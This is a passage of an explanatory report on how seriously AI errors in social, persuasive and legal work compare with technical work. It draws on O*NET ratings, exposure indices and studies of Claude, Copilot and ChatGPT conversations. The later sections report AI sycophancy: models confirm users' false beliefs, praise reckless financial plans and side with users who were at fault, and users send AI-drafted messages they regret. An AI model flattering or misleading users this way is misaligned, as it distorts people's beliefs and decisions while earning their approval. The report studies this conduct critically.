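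The seriousness of error also varies within sales work. Door-to-door salespeople, who are grouped with street vendors, are rated 1.46, and estate agents are rated 3.4. Both persuade people to buy things, but a house costs far more than a magazine subscription. Here the sum at stake is a better guide to how serious an error is than the amount of persuasion involved.

### Two indices that assume people stay in social work

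Economists have combined many of these items to predict which jobs AI will change. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, found that 16 of the 19 main studies they reviewed used O\*NET data in some way. So if several indices agree about work that requires social skill, the agreement may come partly from their shared data.

The best-known index to include the seriousness of error comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, started from an existing measure of AI exposure and asked where AI would support workers and where it would replace them. They call the potential for support complementarity, and they estimate it from these components:

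- communication, meaning face-to-face discussion and public speaking
- responsibility for results and for other people's health and safety
- physical conditions, meaning outdoor work and physical closeness to others
- criticality, meaning the consequence of error and the freedom and frequency of decisions
- routine, meaning how automated and how structured the work is
- the education and training that the job requires

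They then reduce an occupation's exposure score more when its complementarity is higher. Professionals and managers are among the most exposed workers before this adjustment, but they score high on complementarity, so clerical workers are the most exposed after it.

The index's treatment of errors assumes that society is "presumably less likely to fully delegate to AI" where mistakes have grave consequences, as in flying a plane or diagnosing a disease. This is a prediction about what people will allow. If it is right, the most serious errors will seldom come from AI acting alone, because someone will be supervising. But a company that bears little of the damage may skip the supervision. The index also counts face-to-face work as a reason to expect a human to stay involved, without any evidence that AI does such work badly.

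Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the working conditions by their own judgment, and they expect the protection to weaken as AI becomes more precise and people trust it more. They also point out that workers in complementary jobs can still lose out if they lack the skills to use AI.

Usage data are a weak check on the assumption. Singulariki combined O\*NET ratings with records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In occupations rated 3 or higher for the consequence of error, people handed Claude a task in 28.9% of conversations and worked on it with Claude in 40.9%. So people hand over tasks from occupations where errors are serious. The users may not hold those jobs, though, and someone who hands over a task in a chat may still check the answer.

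In *The EPOCH of AI* (2024), Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology score work by how much it draws on five groups of human capabilities, whose initials give the index its name: empathy and emotional intelligence; presence, networking and connectedness; opinion, judgment and ethics; creativity and imagination; and hope, vision and leadership. Unlike O\*NET's six social skills, the list includes normative work. It also includes creativity, which need not be social.

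Loaiza and Rigobon chose these capabilities as ones in which people complement machines. Counselling gets a high EPOCH score because it calls for empathy, whether or not an AI counsellor would give good advice. Even if demand for such work grew, the score would not be evidence that AI fails at it. Using either index to show that AI does harm in social tasks would be circular, because each index is built on the assumption that people remain necessary for those tasks.

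### Why measures of exposure disagree about social jobs

Researchers who measure AI exposure disagree about whether it is higher or lower in socially demanding jobs, and much of the disagreement comes from how they build their measures. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of how easily computers could take over jobs are lower for jobs that need more social skill. They labelled 70 occupations by hand and extended the labels to the rest using nine O\*NET items that they considered obstacles to automation. Because these items included social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others, the estimates were almost certain to correlate negatively with social skill.

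Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, whose measure the IMF economists adjusted, instead compare what AI applications can do with the abilities a job requires. O\*NET's list of abilities, which is separate from its list of skills, includes understanding speech and speaking clearly but not persuading people or sensing their mood. A job that involves a lot of talking can therefore score as highly exposed, and needing to sense people's moods does not lower its score.

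In a 2025 study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues also found high exposure in some jobs with heavy interpersonal demands. They matched people's uses of the chatbot to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities and found that the AI was often providing information, teaching or advising. Sales occupations scored high because much of the work is communicating information. Their measure covers the part of selling that a chatbot can do in text, but not a salesperson's visit to a nervous buyer.

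Air traffic control shows how much a measure's construction matters. The percentiles below, from Singulariki, rank it among all occupations with data for each measure. For the OpenAI measure, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how many of a job's tasks AI could help complete in half the time or less.

| Measure | What determines the score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Expert labels, extended by presumed obstacles | 29th |
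| OpenAI | Tasks that AI could speed up | 49th |
| Microsoft | Activities in Copilot conversations | 59th |
| Felten and colleagues | Overlap between AI applications and abilities | 81st |

Even within the OpenAI measure, controllers score 0.1 with a language model alone and 0.6 with software built around one. Scores can differ this much without anyone being wrong about air traffic control, because one measure can count a controller's constant talking as something AI can do, while another treats dealing with people as an obstacle.

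Settling which measure of exposure is best would not help much with the question of harm, because exposure affects only how many social tasks people could give to AI.

### From occupations to tasks, and from people to AI

A registered nurse's most important tasks include recording vital signs, giving medicines and teaching families about health. O\*NET rates the importance of each task but rates the seriousness of error only for the whole job. If giving the wrong medicine accounts for nearly all the danger and talking to families for most of the social skill, nursing would score high on both. A correlation across occupations would then wrongly suggest that the conversations were dangerous.

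Nurses differ widely on how serious a mistake in their work would be. O\*NET reports that 57% call the result of an uncorrectable mistake extremely serious, while 11% call it not serious at all. The occupation includes school nurses and operating room nurses, so both answers may be accurate. O\*NET's *Computer Programmers* reports that 22% of programmers call the result very serious and 17% call it not serious at all. One programmer may maintain a hospital's drug records and another a page of restaurant menus, so a single rating for programmers would be a poor guide for deciding whether to delegate either job to AI.

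The workers were also rating the mistakes that people make. An experienced counsellor may misjudge how upset a client is, but is unlikely to invent a helpline number. An AI system might invent one and give it to thousands of clients. But it won't make mistakes from tiredness at the end of a shift. The ratings can help predict how serious an AI error would be only where the error resembles a human one and reaches the client in the same way.

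## How often AI succeeds at social and technical tasks

O\*NET's ratings cover the mistakes people make, so they can't show how often AI errs. The largest studies of AI's own work find that it succeeds at least as often in teaching, selling and social work as in programming and engineering, with legal work the main exception. But these studies measure only the written or conversational part of a task, so they leave out much of what makes a task interpersonal.

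### Written assignments judged by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, makes the broadest comparison. It tested 41 language models on 12,078 assignments based on 6,648 O\*NET tasks. GPT-4 first selected the tasks where a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, which kept 11,768 of 18,786 tasks and removed mostly physical work. GPT-5 then turned the tasks into realistic assignments of about 150 words that included all the necessary information. Five models answered each assignment in at most 700 words.

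The judges were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that the assignment was realistic before scoring the five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. Success was a score of 7 or more, which meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across 60,845 ratings, the models succeeded 60.0% of the time. Their answers were at least as good as an average worker's in 49.7% of cases and better in 27.0%.

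The next table covers eight of O\*NET's 22 job families, which are groups of related occupations. The hours are the judges' estimates of how long an assignment would take a person. The last two columns give each family's lead over computing, in percentage points, and the lead that differences in task length alone would produce.

| Job family | Ratings | Success | Average hours | Lead over computing | Lead expected from length |
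|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 | −5.8 | +2.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | 21.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Computing and mathematics | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Education and libraries | 6,050 | 61.0% | 7.5 | +5.4 | +2.8 |
| Community and social service | 2,015 | 61.5% | 11.2 | +5.9 | +1.7 |
| Sales | 2,965 | 62.6% | 4.8 | +7.0 | +4.1 |
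| Personal care | 1,770 | 65.5% | 2.9 | +9.9 | +5.6 |

Success rates in education, social service, sales and personal care were all 5 to 10 points higher than in computing. Management, which needs both analysis and dealing with people, had the same rate as computing. But success doesn't simply rise with social content. The models did best in installation, maintenance and repair (69.0%) and in construction (68.4%), probably because the paperwork in those jobs is fairly simple.

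The success rates are already out of date. The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, and the best ones improved quickly. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, so the differences between families may have stayed accurate longer than the rates themselves.

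### How much task length explains

A longer task gives AI more chances to make a mistake, and the computing assignments were on average about seven times as long as those in personal care. Mertens and colleagues model the probability of success *p* as a function of *T*, the number of minutes the task would take a person:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10}T$$

This gives a success rate of about 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. At the average success rate, a tenfold increase in length lowers success by about 6.6 percentage points. The last column of the table applies this figure to the average lengths. For example, the personal care comparison is between 2.9 and 20.2 hours, which is 0.84 of a tenfold increase on a log scale and corresponds to a 5.6-point difference in success.

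The 6.6-point estimate probably overstates the effect of length because it compares tasks across all occupations, so it also includes anything else that makes the fields with long tasks harder. When the researchers compared tasks within the same occupation, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by about 4.1 points. By that estimate, length accounts for 3.5 points of the 9.9-point gap between personal care and computing, and about 1 point of the 5.9-point gap between social service and computing.

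Both calculations are rough, because a few very long assignments pull the averages up. Across the whole study, the average length was 10.6 hours and the median was 2.75. Still, assignment length seems to explain between a third and three-fifths of the lead in sales and personal care, and less than a third of the lead in social service.

### What the assignments leave out

One of the O\*NET tasks is helping students who need extra support outside class. In the study's version, a student with dyslexia has a literary essay due the next day, and the model must outline how it would use a 30-minute video call to help. An experienced teacher can judge whether the outline is sensible, but the model never has to notice that the student is lost or decide what to do about it.

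Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that every assignment had to fit into a single description, which excludes work that depends on repeated exchanges with other people. The result for social service therefore mostly concerns the plans, letters and advice that a social worker might write, and provides little evidence about tasks such as a difficult home visit.

The design also leaves out much technical work. The models could not open files or use other software, so they answered programming tasks in writing and could not run their code to find and fix errors. This may have lowered the success rate in computing. AI agents can now work on software for hours and test it as they go, so the study's computing figure is a poor guide to their performance.

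Another problem is that judges can count only the errors they notice. In an assignment to split a restaurant bill as a waiter, one model charged two parties $6 each for half a plate of calamari, although the whole plate cost $6 after a discount. Anyone who adds up the bill can find that mistake, but a teacher reading a tutoring plan has no similar way to find out that it would leave the student more confused.

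Relatively few missed errors would erase the social fields' lead. The judges rejected 44.4% of the computing answers and 34.5% of the personal care answers. Assuming the computing judges caught every error and no judges rejected good work, personal care's true error rate would equal computing's if the personal care judges missed 22% of errors. The social service judges would need to miss 13%. The study didn't plant known errors, so it can't show whether the judges missed that many.

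### Conversations with Copilot

Real chatbot conversations are a better test of interpersonal work in one respect, because the user can reply. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed about 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample of all conversations, and half came from those the user had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to match the conversations to O\*NET activities, for the exposure measure described earlier, and to judge whether Copilot had completed the user's task and how much of each activity it seemed able to handle.

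Copilot did best at communicating, teaching, explaining and writing, and worst at data analysis and generating images. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed the same pattern. We would expect the opposite if AI erred more often in social tasks.

But "communicating" here mostly meant giving information to the person who had asked for it. Explaining a tax rule to a confused user has some interpersonal content, because it depends on responding to that user, but it's much easier than telling an employee that they have lost their job. The technical results are also old, and Tomlinson and colleagues note that models have improved dramatically since 2024.

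It's also hard to say when a conversation has succeeded. In a separate check, Hicke and Tomlinson had people judge whether the AI had completed the user's task in conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

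Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the share expected by chance. The human raters' kappa was only 0.25. If two raters each called 70% of conversations complete, they would agree on 58% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they actually agreed on 68.5%. The language model's agreement with the human raters was in the same range, at 0.29 and 0.12.

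Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of the random disagreement, but it can't remove a shared bias, such as a tendency to call any fluent explanation complete. The completion rates for different activities correlated strongly with users' thumbs ratings (above 0.75), so they contain some real signal, but users may have the same bias when they rate. A single kappa for all conversations also doesn't show whether people disagree more about social tasks than about technical ones, which matters most for comparing the two.

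### Claude's results, as judged by Claude

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025 and had Claude assess whether it had succeeded. Claude rated 78% of the conversations about personal life management as successes, compared with 61% of those about software development and 67% overall.

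The personal life management category covers help with everyday tasks. It could include both planning a week's meals and preparing for a difficult conversation with a brother, so not every task in it is social. Comparing it with software tasks is therefore closer to comparing everyday requests with specialised ones. Claude estimated that users could have done 96% of the personal tasks without AI, but only 82% of the software tasks.

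Task length and required schooling explain little of the 17-point gap. By Claude's estimates, a skilled person would need 1.8 hours for the personal tasks and 3.3 hours for the software tasks. At 6.6 points per tenfold increase in length, that difference accounts for less than 2 points of the gap. Software requests also took more education to understand, 13.8 years compared with 9.1 for personal requests. But across all tasks, success fell only from 70% for those needing less than a high school education to 66% for college-level ones.

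Some of the gap may arise because technical failures are easier to see. When code doesn't work, the user often comes back with an error message, which Claude can read in the transcript. Bad advice about a family budget may cause no trouble until long after the conversation has ended. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback, and they describe the measures as accurate in direction but not exact.

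### What people choose to bring

The success rate depends on what users choose to ask as well as on the model's ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, whatever the subject. If 5% of personal requests and 47.5% of software requests are hard, AI will succeed at 78% of the personal requests and 61% of the software requests. A difference in difficulty could therefore produce the whole gap that Anthropic measured, even if AI were equally good at both kinds of work.

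The same report found a success rate of 67% on Claude's public website but 49% on the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. This 18-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between personal and software tasks. Website users can correct Claude and try again, while the business records contain only one request and one reply. Businesses also choose different tasks, especially ones they can automate.

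People may also avoid giving AI the social tasks they expect it to do badly. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companies use Microsoft's Copilot, estimates that 36.6% of the work done in banking consists of activities that do not appear in its Copilot data, such as negotiating contracts. Bankers may doubt that Copilot can negotiate, or they may prefer to do it in person. In either case, a success rate based on actual use does not cover negotiating contracts.

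Better models don't necessarily raise measured success rates, because people respond by bringing them harder problems. Anthropic's later releases also made different comparisons. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when both groups brought the same kind of task. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data.

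Users' experience with AI is unlikely to explain why personal tasks succeeded more often. Long-term users had fewer personal conversations than newer users, so personal requests come more often from people with less practice. If that was already true in November 2025, it would have lowered the success rate for personal tasks.

In a later release, based on usage in spring 2026, Anthropic asked users what AI would never be able to do in their jobs. The most common answers were judgment and understanding context. Respondents, especially those with at least 15 years of experience, also named building trust and managing people. The respondents know the work well, but their answers are predictions and don't measure how often Claude fails at it.

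### Tests of social understanding

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems. Every system gets the same problems, so users' choices don't affect the results. But benchmarks cover social tasks poorly. In a meta-analysis that Tomlinson and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford argue that tests of occupational tasks focus too heavily on software development to represent the full range of work. AI developers therefore get much more feedback about errors in code than about errors with clients.

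Some benchmarks test social understanding, usually with written questions about feelings or about what the characters in a story believe. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) gave six systems from Google and OpenAI more than 19,500 questions, including questions from several of these benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question required of various abilities. The researchers then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate its strength in each ability.

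Social cognition was among the strongest of the AI systems' abilities, with an average score of 4.08 on a logarithmic scale. Language scored 4.02, factual knowledge 5.59, and planning actions only 1.99. The researchers don't assume that the same level means the same thing for different abilities, so the scores for social cognition and planning may not be directly comparable. The gap in accuracy was smaller, with the systems correctly answering 65.2% of the questions that required social cognition and 57.3% of those that required planning.

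To connect these scores to work, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which activities mattered most in their jobs and which abilities each activity needed. Building rapport was especially important in hospitality, sales and client care. Coding was important mainly in numerical and programming jobs, and few people in any field put listening among their main activities. A system's suitability for an activity is then

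$$S = \prod_k \theta_k^{\,w_k}$$

where *θ<sub>k</sub>* is its strength in ability *k* and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight that employees gave that ability. Employees gave social cognition more weight in interpersonal activities, which raises AI's score for them.

Planning can offset much of that advantage, because employees gave it a lot of weight in nearly every activity. With the average scores above, the logarithm of *S* is 4.05 for an activity that depends equally on language and social cognition. If planning makes up 40% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the logarithm falls to 3.23. These weights are invented, but they illustrate why AI might be better suited to a friendly chat with a customer than to a series of meetings to rebuild a client's trust.

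The suitability scores rank activities for a trial and are not success rates. They also rest on a fairly easy test of social understanding, since about nine in ten of the questions that involved social cognition required only a low level of it. A system may do well because it has seen similar questions in training. Working out what a character in a story believes is also simpler than working out why a client has stopped responding.

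### Error rates in interpersonal and legal work

The evidence so far suggests that AI does not err more often on interpersonal and persuasive tasks than on technical ones, at least when the task is to write or explain something. The MIT study deserves the most weight because its judges knew the work and users did not choose the assignments. The Copilot and Claude results are consistent with it, but language models did much of the judging. None of these studies measures errors in a long exchange with an upset client or a reluctant buyer. A conversation counted as a success can also have disempowerment potential, meaning a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or value-laden actions.

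Legal work, which is normative, had the lowest success rate of any job family in the MIT study, at 49.8%. The length of the assignments can't explain this. Legal assignments took half as long as computing ones on average, so based on length alone their success rate should have been about 2 points higher, but it was 5.8 points lower. Within legal work, the study found no clear relationship between length and success.

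The legal figure is also one of the least certain in the study. It rests on 600 ratings of about 120 assignments, with one person scoring all five answers to each. The margin of error would be about 4 points if those five scores were independent, but closer to 9 if each person tended to give all five answers the same verdict. A 9-point margin is at least as large as the gap between legal work and computing.

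If AI does worse in legal work, the reason may not be that the work involves judging what is fair or lawful. The job family includes paralegals, who spend much of their time finding and organising documents. Lawyers may also be stricter than other evaluators about what they would accept without edits, and 700 words is short for some legal documents. But an evaluator who didn't look up every case could have accepted an answer with invented citations, so the true error rate may be higher than the study reports.

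## Records of conversations about personal and moral matters

An AI can do what users ask and still leave them worse off, for example by agreeing that a friend has betrayed them when the friend has done nothing wrong. That conversation would still raise the AI's success rate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found warning signs far more often in conversations about relationships than in ones about software, but much of that gap comes from how they defined the signs.

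What they measured was disempowerment potential, which comes in three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the AI may lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming that a neighbour is spying on them through the television.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking again and again whether they are a good person.
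- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, for example by sending a breakup message that the AI wrote.

The researchers use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. For example, a person who sends an AI-written breakup message unchanged may have wanted to say exactly that.

They also rated four amplifying factors, which they expected to make distortion more likely:

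- **Authority projection:** the user places the AI's judgment above their own.
- **Attachment:** the user forms a strong emotional bond with the AI, for instance as a romantic partner.
- **Reliance and dependency:** the user needs the AI to get through daily life.
- **Vulnerability:** the user is in a crisis, isolated or going through a major upheaval.

### How the conversations got their ratings

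A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on all seven scales as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

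To check the ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations on the same seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Rating a mild case as moderate would meet that standard, but it would wrongly add a conversation to the rates by subject, which count every conversation rated moderate or higher.

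The researchers tested the screening on 5,000 conversations. Haiku had discarded 11.7% of those in which the full method found moderate or severe potential, so the study probably misses some cases.

False alarms could matter more. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe reality distortion potential, which is 0.076% of all conversations and 1% of those that passed the screening. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 100 of the harmless conversations that passed, those errors alone could account for nearly all the severe ratings. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

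### Which subjects had the highest rates

The table combines the paper's rates with further figures from Anthropic's published summary. The three highest rates of potential are slightly higher in the summary's chart (9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6%) than in the paper's text.

| Subject | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% | 0.57% |
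| Society and culture | about 5% | 0.65% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% | 0.34% |
| Legal and government | about 3% | under about 0.1% |
| Business and finance | about 1% | under about 0.1% |
| Software development | under 1% | under about 0.1% |

Most of the conversations behind the middle column are moderate cases. In one moderate example from the researchers, the AI repeatedly tells a user who is distracted and forgetful that these are core symptoms of ADHD. In a severe example, a user wants to bet their life savings on predicting Bitcoin from the phases of the moon, and the AI calls their record impressive. About 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential for distorted actions.

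Opus found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048% of the total) and of actions in about 270 (0.018%). The first figure is a tenth of the number of conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, and the second is a fiftieth of the number with the same potential for distorted actions. Some users became convinced that intelligence agencies were watching them, and some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of their new beliefs. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

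The study found no actual distortion of value judgments, but it counted only cases where users adopted the AI's view and said in the same conversation that they regretted it. Distorted actions, too, counted only if the user expressed regret or resentment. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the true rates are probably higher. However, they had only a handful of known cases to test how well their method detected actual distortion, so the number of false alarms is uncertain.

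Claude rarely misled people by making things up. The most common cause of reality distortion potential was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In such conversations the AI has only the user's account, and the person who could correct it isn't there. This is a reason to expect a low detection rate in interpersonal tasks, even when the user is sensible and the AI is usually right.

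### Conversations that users liked

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This held for all three kinds and was consistent across subjects.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of quality in these conversations, as it was for the invented phone agents, because the chatbot with the better ratings may be the one that confirms more of its users' suspicions. The result also weakens the Copilot evidence in the previous section, which used users' ratings to check how often the AI had succeeded. The user is often the only person who could catch an error in a private conversation, and a thumbs-up suggests that they haven't noticed one.

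Each rating covers a whole conversation, so users may have valued the sympathy and ignored the bad advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

In conversations where distortion had actually happened, ratings were well below average for value judgments and actions but above average for beliefs. The definitions explain much of this difference. A conversation counted as actual distortion of action only if the user expressed regret or resentment, and people who regret following advice seldom praise it. For beliefs, the user only had to be firmly convinced of something false, and someone who thanks Claude for opening their eyes will probably also give the conversation a thumbs-up.

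Developers also train AI on people's preferences, so flattering answers could spread through training. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected the best using a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering answers. The preference model was trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so selecting on raw user ratings might have produced more disempowering answers.

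In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, even within the subjects where it was already most common. The researchers could not tell whether users had grown more willing to confide in Claude or a different group of people had started leaving ratings.

### What the definition builds in

The comparison between relationships and software is partly circular. Under the instructions for rating conversations, wrong code and calculations don't count as reality distortion, and having an AI write code doesn't count as handing over an action. A student submitting an AI-written science paper is rated as no action distortion, but a student submitting an AI-written ethics paper is rated as mild. The screening also removed purely technical conversations before they reached Opus. If Claude assured a developer that an insecure program was safe, the conversation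 would probably count as harmless. The low rate for software is therefore almost no evidence that AI does less damage there.

The ratings also take account of the stakes, one of the rival explanations for harm in social tasks. Opus had instructions to treat flattery as more serious when it concerned medical treatment, legal trouble or large sums of money. This may have raised the rate for healthcare, but it can't explain why relationships came first, because the instructions class romantic decisions and quarrels with friends as medium stakes.

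The high rate for relationships may also partly reflect the state users were in when they arrived. People in a crisis are presumably more likely to ask about their marriage than about a spreadsheet. Disempowerment potential became more common as vulnerability and reliance increased, as did actual distortion among conversations with that potential. Comparing subjects among equally vulnerable users would only partly solve this problem, because Opus rated both vulnerability and distortion, and a desperate tone could have raised both ratings.

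Some results hold despite these objections. The cases of actual distortion do not depend on a comparison with software, so they remain evidence that Claude sometimes helps lead people to false beliefs and actions they regret. The finding about thumbs-ups also holds, because the definition of disempowerment potential does not require users to enjoy the conversation. Comparisons between personal subjects are also less circular than comparisons with software, since decisions about health, money and love can all involve a person's values.

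### Flattery in requests for personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, because it includes only conversations in which users ask what they should do in their own lives. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the researchers kept those of about 639,000 different users and found that 6% were requests for guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged these conversations for sycophancy, considering whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. These criteria apply as easily to financial questions as to questions about relationships.

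Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The other seven subjects, which included health, money, law, parenting and ethics, did not stand out. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. The average rate in all other conversations was about 7%.

High stakes are an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic found many high-stakes questions about law, parenting, health and money. The difficulty of checking answers fits better. Anyone can look up a medicine's recommended dose, but Claude can't find out whether a boyfriend's excuse was true, and no one can look up what God intends for a person's career. But answers to moral questions are also hard to check, and ethics was not among the exceptions. In this study, flattery was associated with interpersonal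 and spiritual subjects, but not with normative subjects in general.

Anthropic's explanation is that users push back more when discussing relationships. They did so in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback would explain only about half a percentage point of the 18-point gap (6% of conversations times a nine-point increase in sycophancy). Hearing only one side of a story probably matters more, or else Sonnet 4.5 may be better at detecting flattery about relationships than about business plans.

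The gap may not be permanent, either. Anthropic trained its next models on synthetic conversations about relationships, then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. In the relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Other parts of its training had changed too, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement.

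### Distress and attachment among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for a much larger service. It counts users per week and individual messages, whereas the Claude study counts conversations.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
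| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer calculated that even the smallest user figure meant about 560,000 people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 Claude conversations (0.08%), which is between OpenAI's figures for the share of users and the share of messages showing attachment. That is roughly what one would expect if the two services were similar, because one user can have many conversations and one conversation can have many messages. But the companies also define attachment differently, so the figures can't show whose users are more attached.

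OpenAI's percentages describe the state of the users, which may have been unrelated to ChatGPT. Its tests of the answers come closer to measuring errors. Clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the answers, so even experts often disagree about what counts as an error.

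Emotional use is a small part of what people do with Claude. According to ForkLog, a 2025 Anthropic study found that people sought things like counselling, companionship or advice about other people for emotional or psychological reasons in 2.9% of conversations, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the total. The 6% who asked for personal guidance in 2026 include people with questions about careers and money, which need not be emotional, so the two figures don't show that emotional use has doubled.

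Averages over all users can hide what happens to the heaviest users. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The New York Times reported that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and that speaking instead of typing made no difference. But lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more, so heavy use could be a result of their troubles as well as a cause.

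## Experiments on flattery, persuasion and dishonest instructions

Experiments can identify cause and effect better than records of conversations can, because researchers randomly assign people to different systems. Researchers have tested how flattering advice affects people after a quarrel, how much a chatbot can change political opinions, and whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them.

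### Flattery after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done, using 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The human answers endorsed the user 39% of the time. The paper reports the models' rate as "48% higher", and its chart suggests this means percentage points, or a rate of about 87%. Both rates cover only answers that clearly took a side, which a typical model did for 885 of the requests.

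The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against every one of these posters, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Random guessing would have sided with them half the time, so this result alone can't show whether the models were flattering the posters or judging the disputes poorly. Adding posts where the forum had sided with the poster would help, because a model with poor judgment would rule against many of those posters, while a flattering model would rarely do so.

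Three experiments with 2,405 US participants tested how flattery from AI affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read an AI answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the flattering AI compared with the critical one.

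| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these changes were 1.04 and 0.49 points on seven-point scales. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who used the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who used the flattering one. Labelling an answer as written by a human made people trust it more but did not change how much the flattery affected their judgment.

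Participants also trusted the flattering AI 6% to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and were 13% more willing to use it again. This fits the thumbs-up ratings that Claude's users gave to potentially disempowering conversations.

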